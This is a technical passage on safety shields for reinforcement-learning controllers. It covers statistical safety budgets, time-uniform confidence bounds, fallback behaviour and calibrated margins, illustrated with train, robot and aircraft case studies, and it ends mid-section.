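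In the algorithm of Feng and colleagues, the charge for an inference is final as soon as the monitor makes it, even if the monitor then discards the resulting bound because it is no lower than the current one. A discarded bound cannot cause an accident, but refunding the charge would let the monitor keep trying until a reading errs far enough in the dangerous direction to produce a false bound. The monitor would be likely to keep that bound, because false bounds are too low and so tend to look like improvements. Suppose the true slope is so steep that only a false bound would improve on the current one. With a charge of 10⁻⁷ per attempt and a refund after each useless result, the monitor could make 36,000 attempts in an hour and have a 0.36% chance of ending up with a false bound, while never having more than 10⁻⁷ deducted from its budget.

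### Spending and investing in statistics

Statisticians who run a series of tests also have to choose whether each test uses up its share of the allowed error probability for good or can return some of it. In alpha-spending, the researcher fixes the total probability α of a false positive and gives each test a part of it. The method comes from clinical trials, where doctors want to look at the results several times and stop early if a drug clearly works. With a single drug, it controls the probability of wrongly declaring the drug effective at any of the looks. With many hypotheses and shares that add up to α, it controls the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false discovery. A safety budget is alpha-spending across many hypotheses, with false bounds in place of false discoveries.

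The shares can be larger in a clinical trial than in a safety budget because each look includes the data from the previous ones, so the errors overlap. With five equally spaced looks and a total error probability of 5%, each look can use a threshold of about 1.6%, compared with 1% under the union bound. A monitor that never reuses a reading does not have this overlap.

In alpha-investing, the researcher starts with a budget for error, called wealth, which shrinks with each test that finds nothing and grows with each discovery. Testing can continue indefinitely as long as discoveries keep coming. The method controls a version of the false discovery rate, roughly the expected number of false discoveries divided by the expected number of all discoveries. This is reasonable for a laboratory that screens thousands of genes and retests the promising ones, because a few false leads among many real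 ones do little harm.

Controlling the false discovery rate would be a poor rule for a train. If each useful bound counts as a discovery, a monitor that produces 36,000 useful bounds an hour at a false discovery rate of 10⁻⁶ will produce an average of 0.036 false bounds per hour, and the expected total grows for as long as the train runs. The thousands of true bounds don't offset a false one. Earning budget from discoveries also gives the monitor more budget for low bounds, whether or not they are true.

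### Policies that learn to spend

The designer can let the inference policy learn a schedule instead of writing one. The inference module still has to enforce the total budget, because penalizing crashes in training would not be enough. Ono and colleagues point out that assigning a large negative value to failure cannot guarantee a limit on its probability.

Feng and colleagues tested learned spending most directly in their Versatile Train case study. The train starts 1,000 m from the station at 30 m/s and has up to 100 one-second cycles to stop within the last 100 m. The hills keep the same shape, but their position along the track changes at random between episodes, so the agent cannot memorise the slope at each point. Each episode has a new budget of 10⁻⁷. Training lasts 400,000 steps, or at least 4,000 episodes, so the union bound on the probability of any false bound during training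 is at least 4 × 10⁻⁴.

Soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trains a single agent both to drive the train and to manage the budget. In each cycle, the agent receives the train's state, the current bound on the slope, the time, the number of unused readings and the remaining budget. It then proposes an action and decides whether to average all unused readings and, if so, how much of the budget to use. If the shield overrides the action, the algorithm still records the proposed action, so the agent learns the consequences of proposing it.

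Two further agents learned only to drive. One made an inference in every cycle and the other in every twentieth, and each inference used a fixed amount of the safety budget. The comparison also included an unshielded agent and one whose shield kept its worst-case bounds. Both received the inferred bounds as information, so that any advantage of the adaptive shield would not come merely from knowing more about the track. Feng and colleagues trained every agent three times from different random starting points and tested each for 10,000 steps.

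They did this for the two combinations of track and sensor mentioned earlier, an accurate sensor on a quickly changing slope and a poor sensor on a very gradual one. The table gives the average scores and standard deviations over the three runs.

| Agent | Accurate sensor, changing slope | Poor sensor, gradual slope |
|---|---|---|
| Learned spending | 9.1 ± 0.3 | 9.1 ± 0.2 |
| Inference in every cycle | 9.6 ± 0.1 | 6.4 ± 0.1 |
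| Inference every 20 cycles | 8.5 ± 0.0 | 8.7 ± 0.2 |
| Worst-case bounds | 5.8 ± 0.0 | 5.8 ± 0.1 |
| No shield | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 9.5 ± 1.2 |

According to the paper, learned spending matches the best fixed rule in both settings. The scores support this for the poor sensor, where the learned policy did slightly better than either rule. With the accurate sensor, it scored half a point less than inference in every cycle, a gap larger than the variation between runs. Three runs are too few to be sure of either difference.

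The scoring adds some doubt. The fixed-track experiment gave 10 points for a correct stop and deducted 0.05 per cycle. Feng and colleagues kept these rewards and added 0.1 for each cycle in which some budget remained, to discourage needless spending. An agent with any budget left therefore gained a net 0.05 per cycle by taking longer. The reported scores seem to include this bonus, because even on flat track the fastest possible trip takes about 24 cycles, which would limit the score to about 8.8 without it. A 40-cycle trip scores 8 points if the budget is empty throughout and 12 if it never runs out. An agent could therefore score half a point more without a faster trip if it kept a little budget for five more of those cycles.

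The bonus is also an odd incentive for saving because it depends on whether any budget remains, not on how much. An agent could use nearly all of its budget at once and still receive the bonus for the rest of the trip. A bonus proportional to the remaining budget would have more directly discouraged spending, although with Gaussian noise there is little reason to save for its own sake. Unused budget only reduces a risk that the designer had already decided to tolerate.

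The agents' learned behavior is more convincing than their scores. In the example trips that Feng and colleagues plot, the agent with the accurate sensor infers often, while the one with the poor sensor waits and averages larger batches. Both stop using the budget in the last few cycles, when the train has to brake whatever the slope is. Neither fixed rule does this. In the bridge case study, the robot likewise uses none of its budget until its lamp has revealed the bridge.

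A designer who knows how noisy the sensor is and how quickly the slope can change could work out a suitable interval by hand and add a rule that stops inference once the train has to brake. Feng and colleagues did not test such a rule, and they trained the agents separately for each combination of track and sensor. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can find a sensible schedule on its own, but it does not show that the agent can beat a schedule designed with the same knowledge of the track.

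## When the remaining budget is too small

An inference policy may propose an inference whose charge exceeds the remaining budget. If 10⁻⁸ remains and the charge is 3 × 10⁻⁸, the shield of Feng and colleagues skips the inference and continues with the bounds it already has. Skipping an inference never makes the system unsafe. It slows the train somewhat, but for other systems it can make the task impossible.

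### One control cycle, step by step

In each control cycle, the policy submits a list of inferences, each with its charge. The shield then follows these steps, which Feng and colleagues set out as Algorithm 1:

1. Collect the measurements that the listed inferences need, and mark them as used.
2. Compare the charge of the next inference with the remaining budget. If the charge is larger, skip that inference.
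3. Otherwise deduct the charge, calculate the bound, and adopt it if it is tighter than the current one.
4. When the list is finished, check the controller's proposed action against the current bounds, and replace it with the fallback if it fails.

After skipping an inference, the shield continues down the list. If 10⁻⁸ remains and the list contains inferences with charges of 3 × 10⁻⁸ and 5 × 10⁻⁹, the shield skips the first and makes the second. It always makes inferences with a charge of zero, even when the budget is empty, because zero never exceeds the remainder.

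A calculation uses up its share of the budget even if it produces a bound that is no improvement, or no bound at all, for instance because a sensor delivered no reading.

### Measurements lost to a skipped inference

As printed, the algorithm marks measurements as used before it checks the budget, so a skipped inference wastes them. Suppose the train has a budget of 10⁻⁷ and the policy averages every twenty readings, using 3 × 10⁻⁸ of the budget each time. After three inferences, 10⁻⁸ remains, so the shield skips the fourth and loses its twenty readings. If it had kept them, it could have averaged them in the next cycle using the remaining 10⁻⁸, with a margin of 1.25σ instead of 1.21σ.

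The remedy is to check all the charges first and mark only the measurements of inferences that go ahead. This is still sound because a skipped inference produces no bound, so its measurements have affected nothing. The decision to skip depends only on the charges and the remaining budget, so it carries no information about the measured values. The composition result therefore covers a later inference from the same measurements as if the skipped one had never been listed.

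The shield must still mark any reading that another inference in the same cycle used. It must also check the charge before it calculates the bound, or at least keep the result from reaching the policy and the controller.

### Why the old bounds are enough

After a skip, the guard still needs a value for every bound it contains. The source of that value depends on whether the unknown quantity is the same everywhere.

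The train's throttle constants θ and φ never change, so a true bound on them stays true. The designer supplies initial bounds that she can justify without measurements, and the shield replaces them only with tighter ones. For a quantity that changes, such as the slope term f(x) along the track, the inference strategy has to include a default that needs no data. For the train, this default is the global limit F. Between measurements, the shield keeps its latest slope bound true by raising it at a rate of k times the train's speed.

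The fallback also remains available. Without a new inference, the train can brake, the robot at the river can stand still, and the aircraft can continue a climb or dive at full acceleration.

### After the budget is gone

Feng and colleagues point out that an agent with no budget left stays safe indefinitely. This means that an empty budget adds no further risk of a false bound, so the original guarantee for the run still holds. But any false bound the monitor has already accepted, such as one on a throttle constant, stays in force until the run ends.

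If all the unknowns are constant, the guard stays as permissive as it was when the budget ran out. On the hilly track, it becomes stricter again as the train moves. For example, at 30 m/s, the earlier bound of 0.5 m/s² permits acceleration when at least 435 m remain. If the monitor then has too little budget left for another inference, the bound rises to 1.0 m/s² after another 200 m, and the guard requires 602 m. After about 280 m, or a little over nine seconds, the guard again requires the worst-case 718 m. The bound is then only 1.2 m/s², far below the global limit of 3 m/s², but the guard must also allow for a further rise of 1.8 m/s² over the train's stopping distance.

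A train that runs on the same track again does better, because the BEST construct calculates new bounds from old ones without using any of the budget. When the train returns to the place where the monitor inferred 0.5 m/s², the monitor can reuse that bound even if no budget remains.

The effect of exhausting the budget depends on what the system can do with its default bounds. The train can still run slowly. At 10 m/s, for example, the worst-case guard lets the train accelerate with 158 m to go. The robot, however, cannot cross the river until it knows where the bridge is, so it fails if it uses up its budget on the way there.

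### Alternatives to skipping

A policy that can observe the remaining budget can keep the shield from refusing a request by lowering the charge to whatever remains and using a wider margin. With Gaussian noise this is usually the best choice, since cutting a charge from 3 × 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁸ widens the margin by less than 4%. With a margin from Chebyshev's inequality, the same cut widens it by 73%.

The policy can also defer the inference until the train has taken more readings. Going from twenty readings to forty narrows the margin by 29%, which more than offsets the widening caused by the smaller share of the budget. But this works only if the unknown quantity changes slowly. On a track where the slope changes rapidly, the old readings are out of date before the train has taken the new ones.

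Sometimes the system can change its behavior to get better data, as when the train varies its commands or the robot walks up to the river. This takes time and energy, but it can save far more of the budget than any adjustment to the charge.

Skipping is the right choice when a tighter bound would not change what the system does, for example on the open line or in the last seconds before a stop.

*Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) describes a shield that replaces any intervention that would exceed a remaining budget with no intervention. The paper treats constant replacement as evidence that the policy has not learned to abstain. A designer could also log skipped inferences, since repeated skips may suggest that the policy requesting them is badly trained.

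The shield in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* has no skip rule. It limits the safety cost of each action to the remaining budget divided by the number of remaining steps, with a stricter limit in dense or changing traffic. The paper says the limit tightens when the budget runs low, but the remaining budget per step falls only after an action exceeds its limit. The paper's guarantee assumes that this never happens because an acceptable fallback always exists. In its driving simulations, the fallback is the available action with the lowest predicted risk of coming too close to another vehicle, and in heavy traffic even that action may exceed the limit. The train's fallback uses none of the budget, so it remains available when the budget is empty.

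### The aircraft that has to wait

In the aircraft case study, the monitor cannot use a wider margin. With a budget of 10⁻⁷, it has to wait for two signals, at 5 and 10 seconds, before it can identify an intruder as compliant at a charge of 10⁻⁸.

Waiting is costly because the aircraft meet after 40 seconds and neither can stop. Each can accelerate vertically at up to 3 m/s². Suppose the shield knows only that the intruder will be within 2,000 m of the plane's original altitude. To guarantee a separation of 200 m, the plane must always be able to get 2,200 m above or below that altitude in the time left. (Feng and colleagues also give the separation as 500 m, but 40 seconds of full acceleration cover only 2,400 m, so the invariant would be false from the start.)

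Under these bounds, the plane can fly level for less than two seconds before it has to climb or dive at full acceleration. The plane is already moving vertically at about 10 m/s when the first signal arrives. By the second signal, it has reached 25 m/s and is about 100 m off its path.

With 30 seconds left, the shield has to allow for a non-compliant intruder whose acceleration could carry it 1,350 m towards the plane's altitude. If the intruder turns out to comply, the shield can drop this allowance.

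In the meantime, inferences from readings of the intruder's altitude and speed can also reduce the manoeuvre, but they draw on the same budget. If they use more than 9 × 10⁻⁸ in the first ten seconds, the monitor has to skip the inference about compliance, and lowering the charge does not help.

The printed order of steps is especially harmful here. Suppose the policy requests an inference from the first signal alone, which would deduct 10⁻⁴ from the budget. The shield rejects the request but still marks the signal as used. The second signal is not enough by itself, so the monitor can no longer recognise this intruder as compliant. Checking the budget before marking the signal would avoid this.

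The agent with the adaptive shield earned an average return of 6.6, compared with 4.5 for an agent with a shield without inference and 6.7 for an agent with no shield. The shielded agents never crashed, while the unshielded agent crashed in roughly one encounter in ten, both in training (about 987 crashes) and in testing (25 crashes in about 250 encounters).

Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with other budgets. The middle columns of the table follow from the error rates of the two signals.

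| Budget per encounter | Signals needed | Compliant intruders the monitor can recognise | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | one | 99% | 10.1 ± 0.4 |
| 10⁻³ | one | 99% | 8.9 ± 0.1 |
| 10⁻⁵ | both | 81% | 8.4 ± 0.2 |
| 10⁻⁷ | both | 81% | 6.6 ± 0.2 |
| 10⁻⁹ | not affordable | none | 6.0 ± 0.6 |

With a budget of 10⁻⁹, the monitor can never conclude that an intruder complies, but the return is still well above 4.5. Therefore, most of the benefit of inference at 10⁻⁷ probably comes from the altitude and speed readings.

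The largest drop, from 8.4 to 6.6, occurs between two budgets that require the same signals. Wider margins on altitude and speed may explain part of it. Another possible reason is that the inference about compliance needs only a thousandth of the larger budget but a tenth of the smaller one, so a policy that uses up its budget early is more likely to run short with the smaller one. The number of skipped inferences would help settle this, but the results tables list only returns and crashes.

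### The robot that searches before it spends

The robot at the river has to find a bridge 2 m long whose centre may be anywhere along a 20 m stretch. It moves at up to 2 m/s in each direction. Its lamp reveals the bridge from within 5 m and gives one reading every two seconds.

The shield lets the robot cross only at a point that is certain to be on the bridge, given the current bounds on the bridge's centre. This requires the margin on the estimate to be at most 1 m. The robot needs both an upper and a lower bound, so with a budget of 10⁻⁷ it can use 5 × 10⁻⁸ for each. The margin is then 5.3 standard deviations of the noise in the averaged readings, so that standard deviation must be below 0.19 m.

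The noise is proportional to the distance from the river, so the robot can meet this requirement by moving closer. Going from 4 m to 1 m away reduces the noise as much as averaging sixteen readings, which would take about half a minute. The trained robot approaches the river in the dark, switches on its lamp when near, and follows the bank until it detects the bridge, and only then uses its budget and crosses.

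It earned an average return of 4.2. A robot without inference earned −5.0, exactly the penalty for spending all 50 steps on the near bank with the lamp off. That robot could not use what the lamp revealed, so it had no reason to give up reward to turn the lamp on. An unshielded robot earned 3.9 and fell into the river about 326 times during training.

The size of the budget made no clear difference. Average returns stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 for budgets between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹ per trip, though at 10⁻¹ there was one fall in the three training runs. A robot that stands in the right place needs little budget, and a larger budget doesn't help one that stays more than 5 m from the bridge, because it gets no readings there.

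### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is not a safe fallback for some machines. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a legged robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) includes robots that are supporting a person or holding a hazardous object among the machines that cannot safely stop. The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes three kinds of stop: cutting the power immediately, stopping under control and then cutting the power, and stopping with the power still on. A robot that needs its motors to stay upright can use only the third.

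For automated vehicles, the goal of a fallback is to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of a car stopped safely on the hard shoulder. The designer must ensure that the car always has a safe route to such a state.

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes a series of fallbacks for when a robot has no permitted action left. The robot first brakes, then backs up to the last state in which it had a permitted action, then searches for a new plan, and finally asks a human to take over, stopping as soon as one of these succeeds. The paper recommends reporting how often the robot reaches each stage as well as how often it collides, because a robot that avoids collisions only by stopping constantly is not useful. But the fallbacks depend on the robot being able to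 brake safely from every state in which it operates.

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, do not assume that such a manoeuvre exists. They consider systems that may lose their vision at any moment, such as a delivery drone whose neural network stops recognising obstacles. The drone could reasonably land in a field but not on a busy road.

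The method relies on a recovery set, a set of states in which the system can stay safe indefinitely without the information it has lost. A drone standing still in a field is in such a state. At every step, the controller makes one plan for the task and a fallback plan that leads to the recovery set using only the sensors that are still reliable. Both plans start with the same action. If the monitor raises an alarm at the next step, the drone carries out the rest of the fallback plan. Otherwise, the rest of that plan plus one more step inside the recovery set is still a valid fallback, so the controller always has one. The proof requires vision errors to stay within a specified limit until the alarm.

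In a simulated landing where vision fails after 1.5 seconds, a drone with a fallback plan climbs away, while one that planned only the landing crashes. In another simulation, the drone has to cross a road and must land if its vision fails. A drone with a fallback plan keeps a landing site on the near side within reach and slows down until it finds a plan that reaches the far side. A drone that looks for a landing site only after its vision has failed lands on the road.

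Sinha and colleagues also tested a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to taxi along a runway. Its neural network was trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings, but the tests included rain, snow and darkness. The fallback was to brake. They used 100 runs to set the alarm threshold and 900 to test it. With a total risk tolerance of 10% per run, they observed no departures from the runway. Over 80% of the runs in which the aircraft braked would otherwise have ended in failure. The fallback evidently works, but the tolerance is a million times larger than the budget of 10⁻⁷ in the collision-avoidance study.

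Running out of budget is easier to plan for than losing vision, because the remaining budget is always known. The designer can require that the system never enter a state from which it needs another inference to stay safe. Feng and colleagues' invariant ensures this by guaranteeing that the fallback is safe with the bounds already in use. Their shield also applies the fallback for only one cycle at a time, so a train that has braked can accelerate again as soon as the guard permits. Sinha and colleagues' method does not allow a return to normal operation after an alarm, even if vision recovers.

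## Operating without a fixed end

On a run with no planned end, a monitor that draws on its safety budget for every inference will eventually use it up. If the unknown never changes, as with a constant fault in a train's throttle, the monitor can instead draw on the budget once for a bound that keeps tightening as long as the train runs. If the unknown changes, the monitor has to keep drawing on the budget.

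### Fixed and changing unknowns

Feng and colleagues call a bound global if it applies to a constant, and local if it applies to a quantity that depends on the system's current state, such as the slope under the train. In practice, the distinction depends on the time span. A brake's efficiency may be constant over one trip, but rain can change it within minutes and wear changes it over months. The slope under the train changes as the train moves, but the slope at any given place on the track stays the same, so a train that runs the same line every day encounters the same unknowns repeatedly.

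### One charge for all times

Suppose a faulty throttle adds an unknown constant to the train's acceleration, and the monitor estimates this constant as the mean of all readings so far, which have Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. For a two-sided bound with an error probability of 10⁻⁶, the margin after n readings is 4.89σ/√n, provided the designer chose n in advance.

If the monitor recalculates and relies on this bound in each of the 36,000 cycles of an hour, the chance that it relies on a false bound at least once is roughly 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the intended figure. On an endless run, a false bound is certain, because the error of a running mean, measured in units of σ/√t, eventually exceeds any fixed limit.

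A time-uniform bound holds at all times simultaneously, with a total error probability of at most α. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, trace the idea back at least to a 1967 paper by Darling and Robbins. They also show that this guarantee is equivalent to the bound being true with probability at least 1 − α whenever someone chooses to use it, even if the choice depends on the data. The monitor can therefore deduct α from its budget once, at the start of the run, and read the bound any number of times.

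### Ville's inequality

Most time-uniform bounds rest on a result that Jean Ville published in 1939. Imagine a gambler who starts with one euro, never goes into debt, and plays games whose odds are fair or against him. His wealth is then a nonnegative supermartingale, meaning that its expected value after the next round, given everything so far, is at most its present value. Ville's inequality states that

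P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

The gambler has at most a one-in-a-million chance of ever holding a million euros, however long he plays and however cleverly he bets.

*Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026) sketches a proof. Suppose the gambler stops as soon as he reaches 1/α and keeps what he has. His wealth is never negative, and its expected value at any time t is still at most one euro, so by Markov's inequality the probability that he has 1/α or more at time t is at most α. Because he stops at the target, he has that much at time t exactly when he has reached it by then. The bound is the same for every t, so it also holds for an endless game.

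*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains that the inequality is exact for certain games in continuous time and "quite tight" in practice, where wealth moves in steps and may overshoot the target.

### From a bet to a bound

To turn the inequality into a bound on the throttle constant, let the gambler bet on the sensor's errors. Write e₁, e₂ and so on for the errors in units of σ, and Sₜ for the sum of the first t. The gambler picks a number λ, and each reading multiplies his wealth by exp(λeₜ − λ²/2). The average of exp(λe) over a standard Gaussian error is exp(λ²/2), so the game is fair. After t readings he has

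exp(λSₜ − λ²t/2).

The gambler makes money with a positive λ if the errors are persistently positive, and with a negative λ if they are persistently negative. The size of λ determines the size of persistent error for which the bet works best. If the gambler keeps λ fixed, the margin on the mean never falls below λ/2 (in units of σ), however many readings arrive.

He does better by dividing his euro among all possible values of λ, which *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) compares to hedging. If he divides it according to a Gaussian density with mean zero and variance 1/ρ, his total wealth is the integral of the individual bets:

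Wₜ = √(ρ/(t + ρ)) · exp(Sₜ² / (2(t + ρ))).

By Ville's inequality, Wₜ stays below 1/α at all times with probability at least 1 − α. Solving Wₜ < 1/α for Sₜ and dividing by t gives the normal-mixture boundary. At every time t, the running mean is within

(σ/t) · √((t + ρ) · ln((t + ρ)/(α²ρ)))

of the true constant.

The monitor never observes the errors, but for each possible value of the constant, it can calculate what they would have been and how much the gambler would have won. It rules out every value for which his wealth has reached 1/α, and the probability that it ever rules out the true value is at most α.

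Howard and colleagues credit this method of mixtures to Ville, Wald and Robbins, among others, and point out that the noise need not be Gaussian. The boundary holds whenever the average of exp(λe) is at most exp(λ²/2). For mean-zero noise bounded between a and b, replacing σ with (b − a)/2 is enough.

### What validity at all times costs

The table compares four margins for the running mean, each with a total two-sided error probability of 10⁻⁶. The train takes ten readings per second, and the mixture boundary uses ρ = 100.

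| Method | When the bound holds | After 1,000 readings | After 36,000 (one hour) | After 864,000 (one day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single bound | At one time chosen in advance | 0.155σ | 0.026σ | 0.0053σ |
| Mixture boundary | At all times | 0.182σ | 0.031σ | 0.0065σ |
| Union bound, equal shares | In every cycle of the first hour | 0.211σ | 0.035σ | none |
| Union bound, shares falling as 1/t² | At all times | 0.228σ | 0.043σ | 0.0095σ |

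After an hour, the mixture boundary is about 19% wider than the single bound and 13% narrower than the union bound over all cycles, even though the union bound covers only that hour. The union bound is loose here because consecutive running means share nearly all their readings, so their errors mostly coincide. Equal shares give a narrower margin than the mixture only during the first 18 seconds or so.

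The designer has to choose ρ before the run, but a rough choice is enough. With an error probability of 10⁻⁶, the boundary is tightest relative to the single bound after about 31ρ readings, which is five minutes for ρ = 100. Setting ρ to 1,160 would make it tightest after an hour, but reduce the margin at that time only from 0.031σ to 0.030σ.

Making a bound valid at all times widens it proportionally less for a safety monitor than for an ordinary experiment, because the monitor's error probability is much smaller. At the usual error probability of 5%, the mixture boundary is at best about 3.0σ/√t, more than 50% wider than the 1.96σ/√t for a bound valid at a single time. At 10⁻⁶, the best mixture boundary is 5.67σ/√t, 16% wider than the single-time bound of 4.89σ/√t. After a year of continuous running with ρ = 100, the mixture boundary at 10⁻⁶ is still only a third wider than the single-time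 bound.

Other boundaries have margins that shrink slightly faster in the long run. Howard and colleagues construct one by dividing time into periods of geometrically increasing length, finding a bound for each period, and adding the error probabilities with the union bound. Their closed-form formula gives a margin of 0.034σ after an hour, and this margin becomes smaller than the mixture's only after several months. They recommend the mixture for most practical purposes.

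If the run has an end, the designer can give up validity beyond it. Mathis and Waudby-Smith (2026), in *Confidence Horizons*, derive bounds that hold from a first reading time m up to a fixed multiple of m. One of these bounds has a margin proportional to 1/t, which is wide at first and very tight at the end. For the one-hour run, this margin would be 0.0265σ after the last reading, 3% more than the single bound. After six minutes it would be 0.26σ, nearly three times the mixture's 0.094σ.

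Mathis and Waudby-Smith prove their guarantees only in the limit of large m. This is a weak basis for an error probability of 10⁻⁶, because Gaussian approximations are least reliable in the far tails. The hourly figures above do not depend on that limit, because a symmetry argument gives the same margin when the noise is exactly Gaussian.

### Why old readings may count again

The running mean reuses the first reading in every later cycle. Feng and colleagues forbid reusing any reading in a later cycle because the policy could choose its inferences based on what the train's movements reveal about old readings. A time-uniform bound avoids this problem because, if it holds at all times, it holds at whichever time the policy picks.

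This requires two conditions. One is that the errors form a martingale difference sequence, meaning each error has mean zero given everything that happened before the reading. (For the mixture boundary, each error's distribution given the past must also satisfy the condition on exp(λe).) The errors need not be independent of the train's movements. Earlier errors may affect its position and speed, as long as the next error still has mean zero given the past. A sensor whose bias persists from one reading to the next violates this condition.

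The other condition is that the monitor fixes the weight of each reading before taking it, just as a gambler has to place his stake before the result. If software discards every reading with a negative error after seeing it, the remaining errors average 0.8σ, and the mixture boundary fails within about twenty seconds.

When both conditions hold, the policy and the controller may both access all past values. The designer no longer needs to give the controller its own accelerometer or withhold stored readings from it.

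The gain in precision is more modest. Even without reusing readings, the monitor could draw inferences from fresh batches of 1, 2, 4, and so on up to 16,384 readings, using a fifteenth of the budget for each. After 55 minutes its margin would be 0.042σ, compared with 0.032σ for the mixture. But that monitor would then have used its whole budget, while the mixture boundary would keep tightening without using any more.

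### Weights that depend on where the train is

The bound on the local slope breaks the condition on weights. It gives most weight to readings from near the train's present position, so the weights of old readings change as the train moves. Since the train's position may depend on the errors in those readings, the weight of a reading may depend on its own error.

Suppose a locomotive takes one reading at each of 1,000 widely spaced points with the same slope. Its controller then returns to the point with the lowest reading, where the guard is most permissive. The monitor uses only the nearest reading and adds a margin of 4.75σ. The noise follows its assumed distribution throughout, so a single error exceeds this margin with probability 10⁻⁶. But the bound is false if any of the 1,000 errors exceeds the margin, which happens with probability of about 10⁻³.

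Feng and colleagues' estimate of the throttle's scale factor θ has the same problem if the monitor reuses readings. The estimate divides by the difference between two commands, so the weight of the earlier reading depends on a command the controller issued later. A least-squares fit avoids this because it needs only sums in which each reading's error is multiplied by the command for that reading, which the controller chooses before the monitor takes the reading.

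For the slope, the designer can tie the weights to the track instead of the train. Suppose she divides a 10 km line into 1,000 stretches of 10 m. Each stretch has its own running mean, which uses only the readings taken there. The monitor has the train's position before each reading, so the weights satisfy the condition. Dividing a budget of 10⁻⁶ equally gives each stretch an error probability of 10⁻⁹.

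After 1,000 readings on a stretch, which takes about 300 passes at 30 m/s, the margin is 0.22σ, or 0.022 m/s² for a sensor with σ = 0.1 m/s². The slope term can vary by at most another 0.025 m/s² within the stretch, so the monitor's estimate of it is accurate to within about 0.05 m/s² everywhere, as long as the track doesn't change. The total risk remains 10⁻⁶ even if the train runs for decades.

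### Which error the inequality limits

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) applies the same inequality to monitors that raise an alarm. It concerns barrier certificates, functions meant to prove that a system stays out of an unsafe region. The method uses an e-process, a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the expected value of the e-process is at most 1 no matter when monitoring stops. An e-process can be built by multiplying together a factor from each step. When it reaches 1/α, the monitor can reject the hypothesis with at most an α probability of a false alarm.

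If the hypothesis covers many values, such as every braking rate below 3 m/s², the gambler plays a separate game against each. *A composite generalization of Ville's martingale theorem using e-processes* (2022) explains that his overall wealth is then his lowest wealth in any of the games.

If the monitor tests the hypothesis that the brakes work, Ville's inequality limits false alarms, in which the monitor stops a train with working brakes. It does not limit missed dangers, so the monitor may still take a long time to detect faulty brakes. For a safety budget, the designer has to test the hypothesis that the brakes are too weak. The shield then treats the brakes as too weak until the evidence rules this out, and α limits the chance that it ever rules this out wrongly.

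*Green SARC* (Besanson, 2026) uses Ville's inequality to budget the money and energy that AI agents consume, rather than a probability of failure. A gate checks the predicted cost of each action, and a theorem limits the total overspending up to any point in a run. The published software does not yet use the theorem and instead checks each action separately with a Gaussian margin.

### When the unknown changes

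Howard and colleagues' bounds remain valid if the quantity changes, but they then apply to its average over all readings so far. Suppose the brakes deliver 4 m/s² during the first ten hours of readings and 3 m/s² during the next hour, after rain starts. The average is 3.91 m/s², and the monitor's bound on it will be precise and correct. A shield that used this bound for the next stop would overestimate the braking by 30%.

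The monitor therefore has to discard its old readings, which it can do by restarting the bound with a new running mean. The policy may use all past data to choose when to restart, because the new bound depends only on future readings. But each restart needs its own allowance for failure. In the betting picture, each restart brings in a new gambler, who starts with one euro and has his own chance α of reaching 1/α euros. The total risk therefore grows with the number of restarts, as it does when the designer renews the budget for every trip.

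With a sliding window, the probability of failure still accumulates as the monitor runs. Suppose the monitor always averages the latest 1,000 readings and uses the margin that gives a single bound a 10⁻⁶ chance of being false. The windows overlap, so the chance of a false bound during an hour is roughly 8 × 10⁻⁴, rather than the 3.6% that the union bound allows. But that chance grows in proportion to the running time, because new noise keeps entering the window.

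How often the monitor has to restart depends on how fast the unknown quantity can change. If braking deceleration can fall by at most 0.01 m/s² per hour and the sensor has σ = 0.1 m/s², the sum of margin and drift is smallest when the monitor averages about half an hour of readings. If the brakes can change eight times as fast, the best period is a quarter as long, so the monitor draws on its failure budget four times as often. Without any limit on the rate of change, old readings support no conclusion about the present. If rain starts and the monitor restarts too late, its bound is false in the meantime because the model was wrong, and the failure budget does not cover that error.

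### A rate instead of a total

If the monitor restarts every hour with an allowed failure probability of 10⁻⁶ each time, its failure rate is bounded, but the bound on its total probability of failure keeps growing. To keep the total within 10⁻⁶ forever, the designer must shrink the probability allowed for each restart, for instance in proportion to 1/j² for the j-th restart. Each restart still has only an hour of readings, so the margins must widen without limit, and eventually the bounds are no better than the designer's initial assumptions.

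With Gaussian noise, that point is very far off. After thirty years of hourly restarts, the charge would be about 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ and the margin at the end of each hour would be 0.048σ, compared with 0.031σ in the first hour. But these figures assume the errors stay Gaussian that far out. Besanson found that Gaussian margins meant to cover 95% of real prediction errors covered only 92%, in a range where data are plentiful. With Chebyshev's inequality, the margin would be about 263,000 times as wide after thirty years as at the start.

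If the margins have a fixed width, no schedule can keep the total probability of failure small over unlimited restarts, unless the noise has hard limits that the margin covers. Each restart brings new noise and the same nonzero chance of a false bound, so the chance of never producing one falls towards zero as restarts accumulate. For a system that operates indefinitely in a changing world, the designer can therefore promise a rate of failure per hour, but can promise a total only for a stated service life. Dividing a total of 10⁻⁶ equally over thirty years of hourly restarts gives each restart 3.8 × 10⁻¹², and the margin at the end of every hour is 0.040σ.

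## Monitors built on learned models

The margins on the train's slope estimates depend on an assumption about sensor noise, such as a Gaussian shape or a hard limit. Designers have no such assumption for a neural network that judges distances from camera images or predicts where an aircraft will be in two seconds. The network's errors depend on the scene and its training data, and designers learn about them only from examples. Conformal calibration uses past examples to set a margin or an alarm threshold that fails on a new, comparable example with at most a chosen probability. Designers can count that probability against a safety budget, but it cannot be much smaller than one divided by the number of examples, so it is usually the largest share of the budget.

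### A margin from past examples

Suppose a network estimates from camera images how far the train is from its stopping point. Overestimates are dangerous because the guard may then permit acceleration with too little track left. In split conformal calibration, the designer sets aside n recorded trips that the network did not train on and follows these steps:

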